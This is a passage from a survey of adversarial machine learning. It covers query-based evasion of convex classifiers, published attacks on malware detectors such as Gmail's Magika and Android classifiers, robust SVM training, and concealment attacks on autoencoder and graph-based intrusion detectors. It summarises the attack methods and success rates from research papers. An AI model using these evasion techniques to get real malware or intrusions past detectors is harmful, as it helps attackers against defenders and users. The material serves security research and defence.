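An attacker may be able to submit items but see only whether the detector accepts them. For example, a spammer can open an account with an email provider and send test messages to it. In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked how many such queries an attacker needs to find an evasion whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. Their method for linear classifiers first reconstructs the boundary.

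*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) shows that an attacker can skip this reconstruction. Its methods work if either the accepted or the rejected region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both regions are convex for a linear SVM, but only the accepted region is convex for a detector that accepts everything inside a sphere, such as Kloft and Laskov's centroid detector.

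Suppose the rejected region is convex and the cost of an attack is a weighted sum of the changes to its D features. All points that cost at most C then form a diamond-shaped region around the original attack, with 2D corners. At each corner, only one feature differs from the original. The attacker submits the corners as queries:

- If the detector rejects them all, it must reject everything between them, so every evasion costs more than C.
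- If it accepts one, the attacker has an evasion that costs C.

The attacker then tries a new cost between the highest one known to fail and the lowest one known to work, and repeats this until the two are close enough. With 100 features, a first evasion that costs at most 64 times the minimum, and a tolerance of 10%, this takes six rounds and at most 1,200 queries. An improved version needs fewer. Nelson and colleagues prove that every method needs at least D queries in the worst case.

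The evasion this search finds changes only one feature, which explains why the attack on the linear PDF detector kept adding the same keyword. In practice, a single feature may not be able to change enough to evade the detector, as with the yes/no indicators in the earlier example.

If only the accepted region is convex, checking the diamond's corners is not enough, because the region may touch the diamond between them. Nelson and colleagues give a randomised method for this case that still needs only a polynomial number of queries. If the rejected region is convex and the attacker measures cost by straight-line distance, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of features.

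These results assume that the attacker can submit any point in feature space and that the detector never changes. A real attacker has to build a working file or message for each query. The queries also surround the intended attack, so a defender who logs them could easily infer the attack. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel may have no convex region, and then the guarantees do not apply.

### Malware classifiers in 2025 and 2026

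Attackers rarely compute gradients in practice, because they usually have easier methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where gradients would have been useful. Gmail used a neural network called Magika to identify each attachment's type and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the same model, so an attacker could know it completely. By changing just 13 bytes per file, Nasr and colleagues made Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats while keeping the files valid. They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account.

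Keeping the production model private would have helped only partly. Attacks that changed ten bytes and were planned on one separately trained copy succeeded 35% of the time, and training more copies raised this rate. Training the model on attacked files lowered its accuracy from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed ten bytes, and to below 90% when they changed fifteen.

Google instead deployed a defence that scrambles the model's input with a secret key, using one round of the encryption standard AES. An attacker who trained 512 copies of the model with other keys succeeded only 20% of the time, even when changing 50 bytes. The defence does not stop an attacker who obtains the key, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still get past it with enough queries.

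Research classifiers without such protection remain easy to evade. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* used several existing tools to alter Windows malware. In its two collections, 98.35% and 92.20% of the altered programs evaded a classifier based on EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows programs.

Larger changes do not always help the attacker when a drift detector also flags samples unlike the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* found that attacks planned on a surrogate generally fooled a malware classifier more often as the permitted change grew. When the attacks also had to get past a drift detector, their success sometimes fell at the largest changes. The detector can flag samples in regions with little training data, which a classifier alone might accept.

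In the broadest recent comparison, *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested Android malware detectors on apps from Google Play. Each app's features are strings that name, for example, the permissions it requests and the system functions it uses. The attackers could add up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps but remove nothing. Herzog and colleagues calculated the results from each fragment's recorded effects on the features. The table gives the average share of detected malware that each attacker hid, excluding detectors designed so that additions can never lower the score.

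| Attacker | How the attacker chooses fragments | Malware hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Blind random | At random from all fragments | 62.3% |
| Informed random | At random from those that change the detector's features | 82.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | By a search guided by queries | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | At random, keeping a fragment only if the score falls | 89.5% |
| Full knowledge | The fragment that lowers the score most | 96.4% |

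Even the attacker who knew nothing about the features hid most of the malware, so keeping a model secret offers little protection when an attacker can add this much code. The attacker with full knowledge hid at least 95.7% of the malware from every existing detector whose score can be lowered by adding code, except RAMDA, from which it hid 64.4%. It hid all of the malware from a linear SVM and from an SVM with evenly spread weights.

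No attacker evaded the detectors whose score cannot fall when features are added. However, these detectors cannot count harmless features as evidence that an app is safe. For the linear SVM, this restriction lowered F1 without an attack from 0.305 to 0.236.

Herzog and colleagues' own detector, MalSets, lost 20% of its F1, compared with 23% for the linear SVM, and started from a higher score. It computes a set of values for each feature string and keeps the highest of each across the app, so harmless strings cannot cancel out malicious ones. A final layer without negative weights then produces the score. MalSets reached an F1 of 0.384, below the 0.481 of a version that allowed negative weights, but still scored higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors tested.

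The protection covers only added features. Herzog and colleagues did not test attackers who remove or obfuscate features, although they acknowledge that both are feasible. The two detectors with five indicators are also protected against additions, since neither has a negative weight, but an attacker can still evade them by removing indicators.

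## Training support vector machines to resist evasion

The number of changes an attacker needs depends on how quickly the detector's score can fall. Training can limit how quickly it falls by minimising the loss under the worst change an attacker could make. This approach, known as robust optimisation, differs from the robust statistics behind the RSVM because it prepares the detector for altered inputs as well as bad training data.

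### The worst-case loss

A linear SVM gives an item x the score g(x) = w·x + b, and its hinge loss for the label y is max(0, 1 − yg(x)). If an attacker adds a change δ to the item, the score changes by w·δ. Suppose the size of the change, ‖δ‖, cannot exceed ε. The attacker can then move the score in the wrong direction by at most ε‖w‖*, where

‖w‖* = the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

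is the dual norm of w. The worst-case loss is therefore

max(0, 1 − yg(x) + ε‖w‖*).

An attack with a score of 1.5 normally has no loss. If ε‖w‖* is 2, the attacker can evade detection by lowering the score to −0.5, and the worst-case loss is 1.5.

The dual norm depends on the norm used to measure the change. The last column of the table gives the largest fall in the score for w = (4, 3, 0) and ε = 1.

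| Limit on the change | Attacker or disturbance it fits | Largest fall in score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes to all features | Someone who changes a few features a lot | ε × largest weight | 4 |
| Straight-line distance | Noise spread over all features | ε × length of w | 5 |
| Change to each feature separately | Someone who can change every feature a little | ε × sum of the weights | 7 |

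All weights in the table are absolute values. For yes/no features, the sum of the changes is the number of features changed. An attacker who adds or removes a few features therefore gains most by changing the one with the largest weight. This is why the earlier detector with five equal weights took more removals to evade than the one with a single large weight.

Training can reduce the worst-case loss on attacks by shrinking the dual norm of the weights. It can also move the decision boundary towards the harmless items, but this causes more false alarms.

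### Regularisation as robustness

An ordinary SVM already penalises large weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is equivalent to protection against a particular kind of disturbance. All the training items share one budget c, so that Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c. If no hyperplane separates the two classes, minimising the worst total hinge loss under this budget is the same as minimising

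c‖w‖* + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ)).

With straight-line distance, the penalty is c‖w‖. The standard SVM uses ½‖w‖² instead, but gives the same solutions for a suitable choice of C.

The proof uses the fact that the classes are not separable, so any hyperplane leaves at least one item on the wrong side. That item already has a positive loss, so using the whole budget on it raises the total loss by exactly c‖w‖*. Spreading the budget over several items cannot raise the total by more, because a disturbance of size ‖δᵢ‖ adds at most ‖δᵢ‖ × ‖w‖* to an item's loss.

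If the classes are separable, every item may lie beyond the margin. The attacker then uses part of the budget to move an item up to the margin before its loss starts to rise, so the penalty gives only an upper limit on the damage. This applies to most SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, which can separate any training set that has no identical items with opposite labels.

For kernel SVMs, the budget limits movement in the kernel's space. With a Gaussian kernel, a change δ in the original features moves an item by

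√(2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖²)),

which never exceeds √2. A small change to the features therefore causes only a small movement if γ is moderate. With γ = 100, however, a change of length 0.2 already moves the item by 1.40, almost the maximum.

This result offers little assurance against evasion because the training items share one budget. If 30,000 training apps share a budget of 300 changed features, the average app can change by only a hundredth of a feature. Giving each of m items the full budget would multiply the penalty by m. Xu and colleagues consider this too conservative, since random disturbances rarely all take their worst values at once. Attackers, however, can alter every attack to make it more likely to be accepted, while the harmless items stay unchanged.

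The usual penalty also corresponds to straight-line distance, which does not match an attacker who changes a few features completely. Xu and colleagues suggest studying how the data varies before choosing a norm. For example, one can split the training set in half, treat one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and measure the direction and size of the differences.

### Preparing for deleted features

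Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, train an SVM for the case in which up to K features of each item disappear. A spammer might stop using certain words, or a sensor might fail. Deleting a feature sets it to zero, so the score loses that feature's contribution, wⱼxⱼ. The method solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ) + sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the sum of the K largest values of yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ for item i. These are the K features that do most to put the item on the right side. If three features contribute 2, 1 and 0.5 to an attack's score and b is zero, the score is 3.5. With K = 2, the worst deletion removes the first two and leaves a score of 0.5, so the worst-case loss is also 0.5.

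The difficulty is that the K most important features change as training adjusts w. Globerson and Roweis replace sᵢ with the smallest value of

Kz + Σ vⱼ, subject to z + vⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ and vⱼ ≥ 0.

Here z is a cut-off, and vⱼ is the amount, if any, by which the jth contribution exceeds it. In the example, z = 1 and v = (1, 0, 0) give 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the sum of the two largest contributions. The whole problem then becomes a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve.

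The number of variables in this program is roughly the number of items times the number of features. Globerson and Roweis consider it feasible for about 1,000 of each. For 30,000 apps with 10,000 features, it would have about 300 million variables. They also found no obvious way to use kernels, because deleting a feature changes the kernel.

Globerson and Roweis tested the method on handwritten digits, training on 50 images of each digit and then deleting up to 150 of the 784 pixels. Its error rose more slowly than a standard SVM's. On a public collection of 4,601 emails, it was more accurate than the standard SVM even when no features were missing. However, the detectors had only 50 training emails, and Globerson and Roweis suspect that the standard SVM may have overfitted them. On their own collection of 5,000 emails, the method's advantage disappeared once more than 20 of the 185 features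 were missing.

The method trains a classifier to withstand the most damaging deletion of K features, but the digit test deleted pixels at random. The best K was therefore smaller than the number of pixels deleted. For the digits 4 and 7 with 50 missing pixels, accuracy improved up to K = 25. Globerson and Roweis chose K using images with the same number of deletions as the test images, whereas a defender would have to guess how many features an attacker will remove.

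### Guessing the strength of an attack

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012), in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, let attacks change in any direction but keep harmless items fixed. Their training problem has the same form as Globerson and Roweis's, except that sᵢ is the largest fall in score the attacker can cause, and is zero for harmless items. They define two attack models.

In the free-range model, the attacker can move each feature up to a fraction C_f of the distance to its smallest or largest valid value. At C_f = 0 the attacker can't change anything, and at C_f = 1 they can turn any attack into any possible item. The features then hold no reliable information, so an SVM trained for this case can do no better than put everything in one class.

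The restrained model assumes that an attack loses some of its usefulness as it moves away from its original form. The attacker moves it towards a target t, such as the average harmless item, and the change to feature j cannot exceed

C_ξ × (1 − C_δ|tⱼ − xⱼ| / (|xⱼ| + |tⱼ|)) × |tⱼ − xⱼ|.

The constants C_ξ and C_δ lie between 0 and 1. A larger C_ξ permits more movement, and a larger C_δ permits less. If a feature is 1 in the attack and 3 in the target, the fraction inside the brackets is 2/4. With C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.5, the attacker can cover three quarters of the distance and raise the feature to 2.5.

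Zhou and colleagues simulated attacks by moving each malicious test item partway towards a random harmless one. The table shows accuracy over both classes for some of their settings. The figures for the standard SVM come from the restrained-model tests, and its figures from the free-range tests differ by at most about two percentage points.

| Data | Detector | No attack | 30% of the way | 50% | 70% |
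|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | Standard SVM | 88.4% | 81.2% | 76.1% | 68.6% |
| Spam emails | Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 87.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% | 80.4% |
| Spam emails | Restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 87.4% | 86.0% | 84.9% | 80.4% |
| Web spam | Standard SVM | 87.1% | 76.9% | 65.9% | 51.2% |
| Web spam | Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 68.4% | 64.9% | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| Web spam | Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 85.5% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 64.1% |

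On the emails, both models gave good protection and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point when there was no attack. The web pages were harder to separate, and the free-range model lowered accuracy on them by almost 19 points even without an attack. With C_f at 0.7 or 0.9, its accuracy was 60.6% at every attack strength, which suggests that it put every page in the same class.

The restrained model loses less accuracy when the attack's strength is guessed wrongly. Zhou and colleagues say that without an attack, it lost no accuracy on the web pages, but their results show a loss of about five points at C_ξ = 0.9. They recommend assuming fairly strong attacks when using the restrained model and keeping C_f at or below 0.3 when using the free-range model, though even C_f = 0.3 lowered accuracy on the web pages by 11 points.

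The restrained model can also leave out an important attack, in which the attacker adds a missing feature. If an attack lacks a feature, xⱼ is 0 and the fraction inside the brackets is 1. With C_δ = 1, the setting used for the web pages, the formula then allows no change to that feature, so training does not prepare the detector for its addition. Zhou and colleagues' simulated attacks could add missing features, which may explain some of the remaining errors. They report accuracy without a separate false positive rate, so it is unclear how the detectors would perform where attacks are rare.

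### Limiting every weight

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), Demontis, Melis and colleagues designed an SVM to resist attackers who change a limited number of features. They started from Drebin, a linear SVM that detects Android malware using yes/no features for whether an app contains particular strings, such as permissions or web addresses.

If an attacker changes K such features, the score falls by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights, and so by at most K times the largest one. The new detector, Sec-SVM, limits every weight directly:

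minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ)), subject to lⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every feature j.

Training an SVM with limits on its weights remains a convex problem. The only extra step is to reset any weight outside its limits to the nearest permitted value after each update. The limits can differ between features, for example because some are harder to change. Tight limits force the SVM to spread its weight over many features, including redundant ones, which makes the model less compact.

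Demontis and colleagues chose the limits by training SVMs with several settings and simulating attacks on each. They picked the setting that maximised the detection rate without attacks plus 0.01 times the average detection rate under attack. The small factor prevents a large loss of ordinary accuracy in exchange for security.

Demontis and colleagues used 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones, trained on 30,000 apps at a time, and kept the 10,000 most informative features. The attacker knew all the weights and changed the most influential features first. At a false positive rate of 1%, the standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's did so only after fifteen. They describe this as a roughly tenfold improvement, although the ratio is 7.5. The largest weight was about 0.5 in Sec-SVM and 2.5 in the standard SVM.

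Without attacks, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the standard SVM. An ensemble that averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on random subsets of the apps and features, detected over 96% of the malware at the same false positive rate. Averaging also spreads the weights, but less evenly than Sec-SVM does. The ensemble had a largest weight of about 1 and was easier to evade.

Sec-SVM gave features found in malware larger weights than features found in harmless apps, so an attacker now gained more by removing suspicious features than by adding harmless ones. Removal is usually harder because the malware may need those features to work. After enough changes, however, the altered malware had almost the same features as harmless apps, and no choice of weights could separate them.

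### Bounded weights in later tests

Sec-SVM became a common baseline, but later attacks changed far more than fifteen features. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) tested both Drebin and a version of Sec-SVM that clips weights during training. The attack copies working pieces of code from harmless apps into malware. According to Herzog and colleagues, it produced an evasive version of every malware sample in all four configurations tested. Each piece of code can add many features, so spreading the weights hinders the attacker less than it would if each feature required a separate change.

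*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a recent Android competition that also allows more changes than the fifteen that had reduced Sec-SVM's detection rate to 60%. A detector must first have a false positive rate of at most 1%. The organisers then measure its detection rate when an attacker changes up to 25, 50 and 100 features, and the result at 100 decides the winner.

In Herzog and colleagues' 2026 comparison, Sec-SVM scored an F1 of 0.269 without attacks, and the standard linear SVM scored 0.305. An attacker who added random code without knowing the features hid 68.5% of the malware from Sec-SVM and 66.8% from the standard SVM. Sec-SVM did slightly better against the AdvDroidZero attack, which hid 72.9% of the malware from it and 78.4% from the standard SVM. Herzog and colleagues set the same limit on positive and negative weights, so this version of Sec-SVM may have lacked the earlier version's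 extra protection against additions.

Retraining on the attacks helped only a little. In a separate test, an attacker with full knowledge altered all new malware, and the detectors retrained each month on correct labels for the 400 apps they were least certain about. When the attacker stopped altering an app as soon as Sec-SVM accepted it, the share of malware that evaded detection fell from 100% to 85.8%. When the attacker continued until the app's classification was no longer uncertain, making the app less likely to be labeled, the share was 90%. Sec-SVM's F1 was at most 0.055 in these tests, and the standard SVM's was zero.

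### Features that an attacker cannot remove

Another approach is to choose features that are hard to change. Every Android app has a manifest, a file that lists its permissions and components. An app needs the corresponding permission to send text messages, so malware that sends them cannot simply delete that permission from the manifest. Demontis and colleagues trained a version of Sec-SVM on manifest features alone to see whether this would make malware harder to disguise. In tests without evasion attacks, this version detected significantly less malware than the version trained on all the features.

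A detector that uses only the manifest also leaves the attacker free to add features, because requesting an extra permission does not stop an app from working. Adding a permission with a negative weight still lowers the score, so the detector must also restrict how it uses the features.

The manifest can still help against automated obfuscation. Demontis and colleagues used the commercial tool DexGuard to apply seven kinds of obfuscation, none designed to evade their detectors. At a false positive rate of 1%, every detector kept a detection rate of at least 90%. The strongest obfuscation encrypted much of the code but left most of the manifest intact, so detectors that used all features still had useful evidence. Here Sec-SVM with all features usually detected more than the manifest-only version and the standard SVM.

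### Scores that additions cannot lower

A monotonic classifier never lowers its score when a feature increases. Linear SVMs without negative weights, such as the earlier detectors with five indicators, are monotonic, so an attacker who can only add features cannot evade them. This guarantee does not require an estimate of the attack's strength.

The features must also be monotonic. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that histograms usually are not. If 10 of a file's 100 bytes are suspicious, their share is 10%. Adding 100 harmless bytes halves it to 5%, so an attacker can lower the score even if every weight is positive. Raw counts avoid this problem because the number of suspicious bytes stays at 10. Positive weights alone therefore do not make the byte frequencies that Payl uses safe.

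The same paper proves that every classifier robust to a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitably processed features. In principle, requiring a monotonic classifier therefore need not reduce accuracy compared with other robust classifiers. Finding those features is difficult, so the paper proposes ERDALT, which learns the feature processing and the monotonic classifier together.

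With existing features, making a detector monotonic can greatly reduce its performance. Herzog and colleagues compared monotonic and unrestricted versions of several detectors on unaltered apps. The boosted trees in the table combine many decision trees, each of which corrects errors made by the earlier ones.

| Detector | F1, unrestricted | F1, monotonic | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.305 | 0.236 | 23% |
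| Boosted trees | 0.381 | 0.239 | 37% |
| Neural network | 0.375 | 0.131 | 65% |
| MalSets | 0.481 | 0.384 | 20% |

The monotonic versions resisted added code without being retrained on attacks. But requiring positive weights only in the neural network's last layer halved its F1 to 0.175 and still let a full-knowledge attacker hide all the malware, because added features could lower the values that reached this layer.

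Because harmless features cannot lower an app's score, a harmless app that contains every feature the detector recognises in a piece of malware must score at least as high as that malware. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of the malware when detectors used 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000 features, and 3% when the detector processed every string. Using more features raised the F1 of the monotonic boosted trees from 0.239 to 0.282 but lowered the monotonic linear SVM's F1 from 0.236 to 0.204.

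Herzog and colleagues also cite a 2018 test by Incer and colleagues on Windows programs, in which making boosted trees monotonic reduced the detection rate by about 13%. These losses are hard to compare across data sets, but they are larger than the small loss Demontis and colleagues found with Sec-SVM. A monotonic detector is worth the loss in detection if attackers can easily add content but cannot easily remove the evidence against them.

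Other restrictions may work better than monotonicity if attackers can remove content from a file. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compared monotonic classifiers with models trained to withstand specified insertions and deletions. For each of 3,461 malicious PDFs, a verifier checked whether any permitted change could evade detection. The monotonic classifiers did better against insertions, but the models trained for both kinds of change were more robust when the attacker could make unrestricted changes.

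### Matching restrictions to features

A single limit for all features rarely describes a real attacker. The right restriction for a linear detector depends on which way an attacker can change each feature.

| What the attacker can do | Weights the attacker can exploit | Useful restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Add the feature but not remove it | Negative | Permit no negative weight |
| Remove the feature but not add it | Positive | Keep positive weights small |
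| Add or remove it | Both | Limit the size of all weights |
| Neither | None | None needed |

The first row applies to an Android permission that malware needs. The third applies to a web address in an app's code, because an attacker can add one in code that never runs and hide an existing one by encrypting it. Sec-SVM can account for these differences by limiting each weight separately, and Zhou and colleagues suggest using a different attack strength for each feature.

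Changing how the detector extracts features can also make those features harder to manipulate. Demontis and colleagues suggest examining only functions that the app can call. Adding a web address to unused code would then have no effect, so the attacker would have to change code that runs and still keep the app working.

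## Autoencoder and graph detectors under attack

Many newer anomaly detectors use a neural network where older ones used a one-class SVM. Some contain an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce normal data. Others represent activity as a graph, such as a map of which computers connect to each other, and learn which connections are normal.

### Scoring by reconstruction error

Because an autoencoder trains on normal data alone, it should rebuild normal items well and unfamiliar ones badly. If an item has values r₁ to rₙ and the autoencoder outputs v₁ to vₙ, the reconstruction error is usually

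(1/n) Σ (rᵢ − vᵢ)².

The operator sets the alarm threshold at a high percentile of the errors on normal data. At the 99.5th percentile, about 0.5% of normal readings exceed it, or about 432 a day for a plant that takes one reading a second. Averaging the error over several readings removes many of these false alarms, but it can also hide a short attack.

A low reconstruction error shows only that the autoencoder can copy the item. Training reduces the error on normal data but does not force it to be high on other data. Suppose two sensors normally show almost the same value, between 4 and 6, and an autoencoder compresses each pair of readings to its average and outputs that average twice. It copies normal pairs almost perfectly, but it also copies the abnormal pair (50, 50) perfectly.

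Now suppose that an attack on the plant changes the readings to (9, 7). The output is (8, 8) and the error is 1, which raises an alarm. An attacker who controls the second sensor can report 9 instead of 7, and the error falls to zero. If the attacker instead replays yesterday's reading of 5, the pair becomes (9, 5), the output is (7, 7) and the error rises to 4, because 5 is a normal reading on its own but does not fit the first sensor's reading of 9.

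### False readings from industrial sensors

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) tested such attacks on two water distribution systems: a simulated network with 43 sensors and a real testbed, WADI, from which they used 82 sensors. Their attacker only hides an attack in progress and does not interfere with the detector's training, unlike the poisoner who retrains an industrial detector with false readings.

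They compared three methods:

- In a replay attack, the attacker sends readings recorded at the same time on an earlier day.
- An attacker with full knowledge of the detector finds the sensor with the largest error, tries other values from its normal range, and repeats this until the total error is below the threshold.
- An attacker who does not know the detector records normal readings and trains another autoencoder on them. During the attack, this autoencoder turns the real readings into more normal ones, which the attacker sends to the detector.

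The table gives the share of attack time steps that the detector flagged. In the "one controller" rows, the attacker can change only the sensors connected to a single control computer.

| Concealment | Simulated network | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 68% |
| Replay, all sensors | 0% | 7% |
| Full-knowledge search, all sensors | 14% | 7% |
| Attacker's autoencoder, all sensors | 14% | 31% |
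| Replay, one controller | 36% | 64% |
| Full-knowledge search, one controller | 34% | 12% |
| Attacker's autoencoder, one controller | 34% | 36% |
| Attacker's autoencoder, sees only one controller's sensors | 39% | 45% |

An attacker who controls every sensor needs no machine learning, because they can replay a complete recording of a normal day, which contains no contradictions. With fewer sensors, replay can make detection more likely, as in the example above. In one series of tests on the simulated network, replay raised the detection rate above 60% unless it covered at least 40 of the 43 sensors. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails if the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors. Their other results do not fit this general rule. Replaying one controller's sensors lowered the detection rate to 36%, and on WADI, replaying as few as three sensors could help the attacker.

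The attacks are fast enough to use on a working plant. The attacker's autoencoder took about 5 milliseconds per reading on WADI, and 16 hours of recorded normal data were enough to train it. In a live test, the detector caught four of five unconcealed manipulations of the plant. It caught none when the attacker concealed them with either the search or the autoencoder, though the attacker controlled all the sensors in this test.

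The autoencoder attack also worked against two other types of neural network, so replacing one reconstruction model with another gives little protection. Erba and colleagues note that authenticating sensor signals would prevent the manipulation but hinder normal operations. Many devices in such plants are decades old and do not support authentication. Authentication would also fail if the attacker controlled the device that signs the readings.

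### Altering traffic without changing its function

An attacker on a network has to produce packets that still function as intended. In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked the detector Kitsune. Kitsune uses a group of autoencoders to score running statistics of packet sizes, counts and timing, and does not inspect packet contents. Their attacker can delay the malicious packets and insert extra ones between them, within a limit on the added time and traffic.

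The attack first uses a neural network to generate feature vectors close to a surrogate model's decision boundary, on the harmless side. It then tries many combinations of delays and extra packets and keeps those whose features come closest to these vectors. Aiming for the boundary usually requires smaller changes than imitating typical harmless traffic, and it raised the evasion rate by 10 to 20 percentage points in most tests.

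The evasion rate in the table is the share of previously detected malicious packets that no longer raise an alarm. The attacker never queries Kitsune.

| Attack | Attacker knows the features | Attacker must guess the features |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 99.4% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing | 98.7% | 82.7% |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% |
| Denial of service via SSDP | 78.5% | 53.2% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% |
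| Distributed denial of service | 55.9% | 33.1% |

The distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack was the hardest to hide because its original error was many orders of magnitude larger than the others'. The evasion attack reduced the DDoS scores by more than 99.99%, but many were still above the threshold.

Han and colleagues replayed the altered traffic on a test network to check that the attacks still worked. The botnet scan found the same eight vulnerable devices as before. The denial-of-service attacks also worked, but the added delays reduced their traffic per second. All these attacks depend on volume or repetition, which leaves plenty of room to rearrange packets. An attack that consists of one malicious request would leave much less room, but a detector that ignores packet contents is unlikely to notice it anyway.

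### Detecting changes to packet timing

If the main detector cannot recognise altered traffic, a second detector might look for signs of the alteration. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (July 2026), Bunzel and Siwakoti designed two such detectors to detect an attack called PANDA.

PANDA turns packets into images so that an attacker can use gradient methods from image recognition. It writes each packet as 235 bits, which encode the time since the previous packet, the addresses, the port numbers and the length. It stacks 235 packets into a square image with one row per packet. The surrogate detector is an autoencoder trained on harmless images. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of the reconstruction error, so about 5% of harmless images would raise an alarm.

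The attack uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every permitted value up or down by the same amount ε, depending on the sign of its gradient. PANDA permits changes only to the first 32 columns, which hold the timing, so the addresses, ports and lengths stay the same.

The first added detector measures where the reconstruction error lies. For an image x and its reconstruction x̂, it computes

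S = (sum of |x − x̂| over the 32 timing columns) / (sum of |x − x̂| over all 235 columns)

and flags the image if S is at least 0.160. An error spread evenly over the image would give 32/235, or 0.136, so the threshold is only slightly higher. For network cameras, the average score was about 0.037 without the attack and 0.32 with it. For an attack that forges the link between network and hardware addresses, the scores were much closer, at about 0.12 and 0.19.

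The second detector feeds only the timing bits of 235 consecutive packets into a small autoencoder trained on clean traffic. It flags this window of packets if the reconstruction error is above 0.36.

| Added detector | Clean windows flagged | Altered windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the error | 2 of 39,058 | 38,947 of 39,058 (99.7%) |
| Timing bits only | 1 of 1,342 | 1,323 of 1,342 (98.6%) |

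The first detector has a serious weakness that is not visible in the overall rates. On a Lenovo smart bulb, it caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans. It missed just 111 windows in total, so these two cases together can have had at most about 150 of the 39,058 altered windows. A device that sends little traffic hardly affects the overall rate, but an attacker may choose to target it.

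The 99.7% was also measured on images in a computer's memory, not on network packets. Bunzel and Siwakoti set ε to 0.5, which can change a timing bit from 0 to 0.5, a value no real packet can contain. When they saved the altered traffic as packets and read it back, the main detector's error returned almost to its level before the attack. Packet times must be whole microseconds and in chronological order, and enforcing this undid most of the attack's changes. Bunzel and Siwakoti tested the second detector on the saved packets, so its 98.6% was measured mostly on traffic that would no longer have evaded the main detector.

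An evasion has to lower the reconstruction error, but the attack's printed formula moves the timing bits in the direction that raises it, and according to the appendix the error peaks at the chosen ε. If this is more than a misprint, the altered windows were easier to detect than real evasions would be.

Bunzel and Siwakoti assume the attacker does not know about the added detectors, and acknowledge that an attacker who did know could weaken them by changing other fields. Suppose the timing columns have an error of 20 and the other columns have 80. Then S is 0.20 and the first detector flags the image. Adding 30 to the error outside the timing columns lowers S to 20/130, or 0.154, which passes. But the total error also rises from 100 to 130, so this works only if the total stays below the main detector's threshold.

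### Hiding an edge in a network graph

A graph detector for network traffic represents each computer as a node and each connection or login as an edge. Most build one graph from the events in a fixed period, such as an hour. A graph neural network computes a vector for each node from its own features and those of its neighbours, and the detector scores each edge by how well its two nodes fit together. The score of one edge therefore depends on other edges, and an attacker who controls a computer can add edges by making connections.

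Suppose that office computers have the vector (1, 0) and servers have (0, 1). The detector describes each computer by the average of its own vector and those of the computers it contacted, leaving out the connection being checked. It raises an alarm if the inner product of the two computers' averages is below 0.5. When an infected office computer logs in to a server and neither has any other connections, the inner product is 0. If the infected computer first connects to two other servers, its average becomes (1/3, 2/3), the inner product rises to 0.67, and the login raises no alarm.

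Zhao and Hassan tested this kind of evasion in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (September 2026). They rebuilt five published detectors in a common framework and attacked three of them, Argus, Euler and VGRNN, with a method first developed to hide improper access to medical records. The method uses the detector's gradients to choose "covering edges" that hide an attack edge without raising alarms themselves.

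The tests used four data sets. LANL contains records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, OpTC comes from a simulated company network, CI-2017 is a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, and Campus comes from a large network gateway. In four of the twelve combinations of detector and data set, the detector had flagged no attack edges, so there were no detections to evade. The table shows the other eight.

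| Detector and data | Attack edges flagged | Added edges that hid them all |
|---|---|---|
| Argus, LANL | 352 | 2 |
| VGRNN, LANL | 371 | 2 |
| VGRNN, CI-2017 | 3 | 2 |
| Euler, LANL | 407 | 5 |
| Euler, OpTC | 1,059 | 10 |
| Argus, OpTC | 1,053 | 20 |
| VGRNN, OpTC | not given | 93.8% hidden with 50 |
| Argus, CI-2017 | 145 | none hidden with 50 |

The limit applies to each attack edge separately, so hiding all 352 edges from Argus could take up to 704 additions, which is still very few among millions of ordinary events. The result for VGRNN on CI-2017 is weak evidence because the detector had originally caught only three of 119 attack edges.

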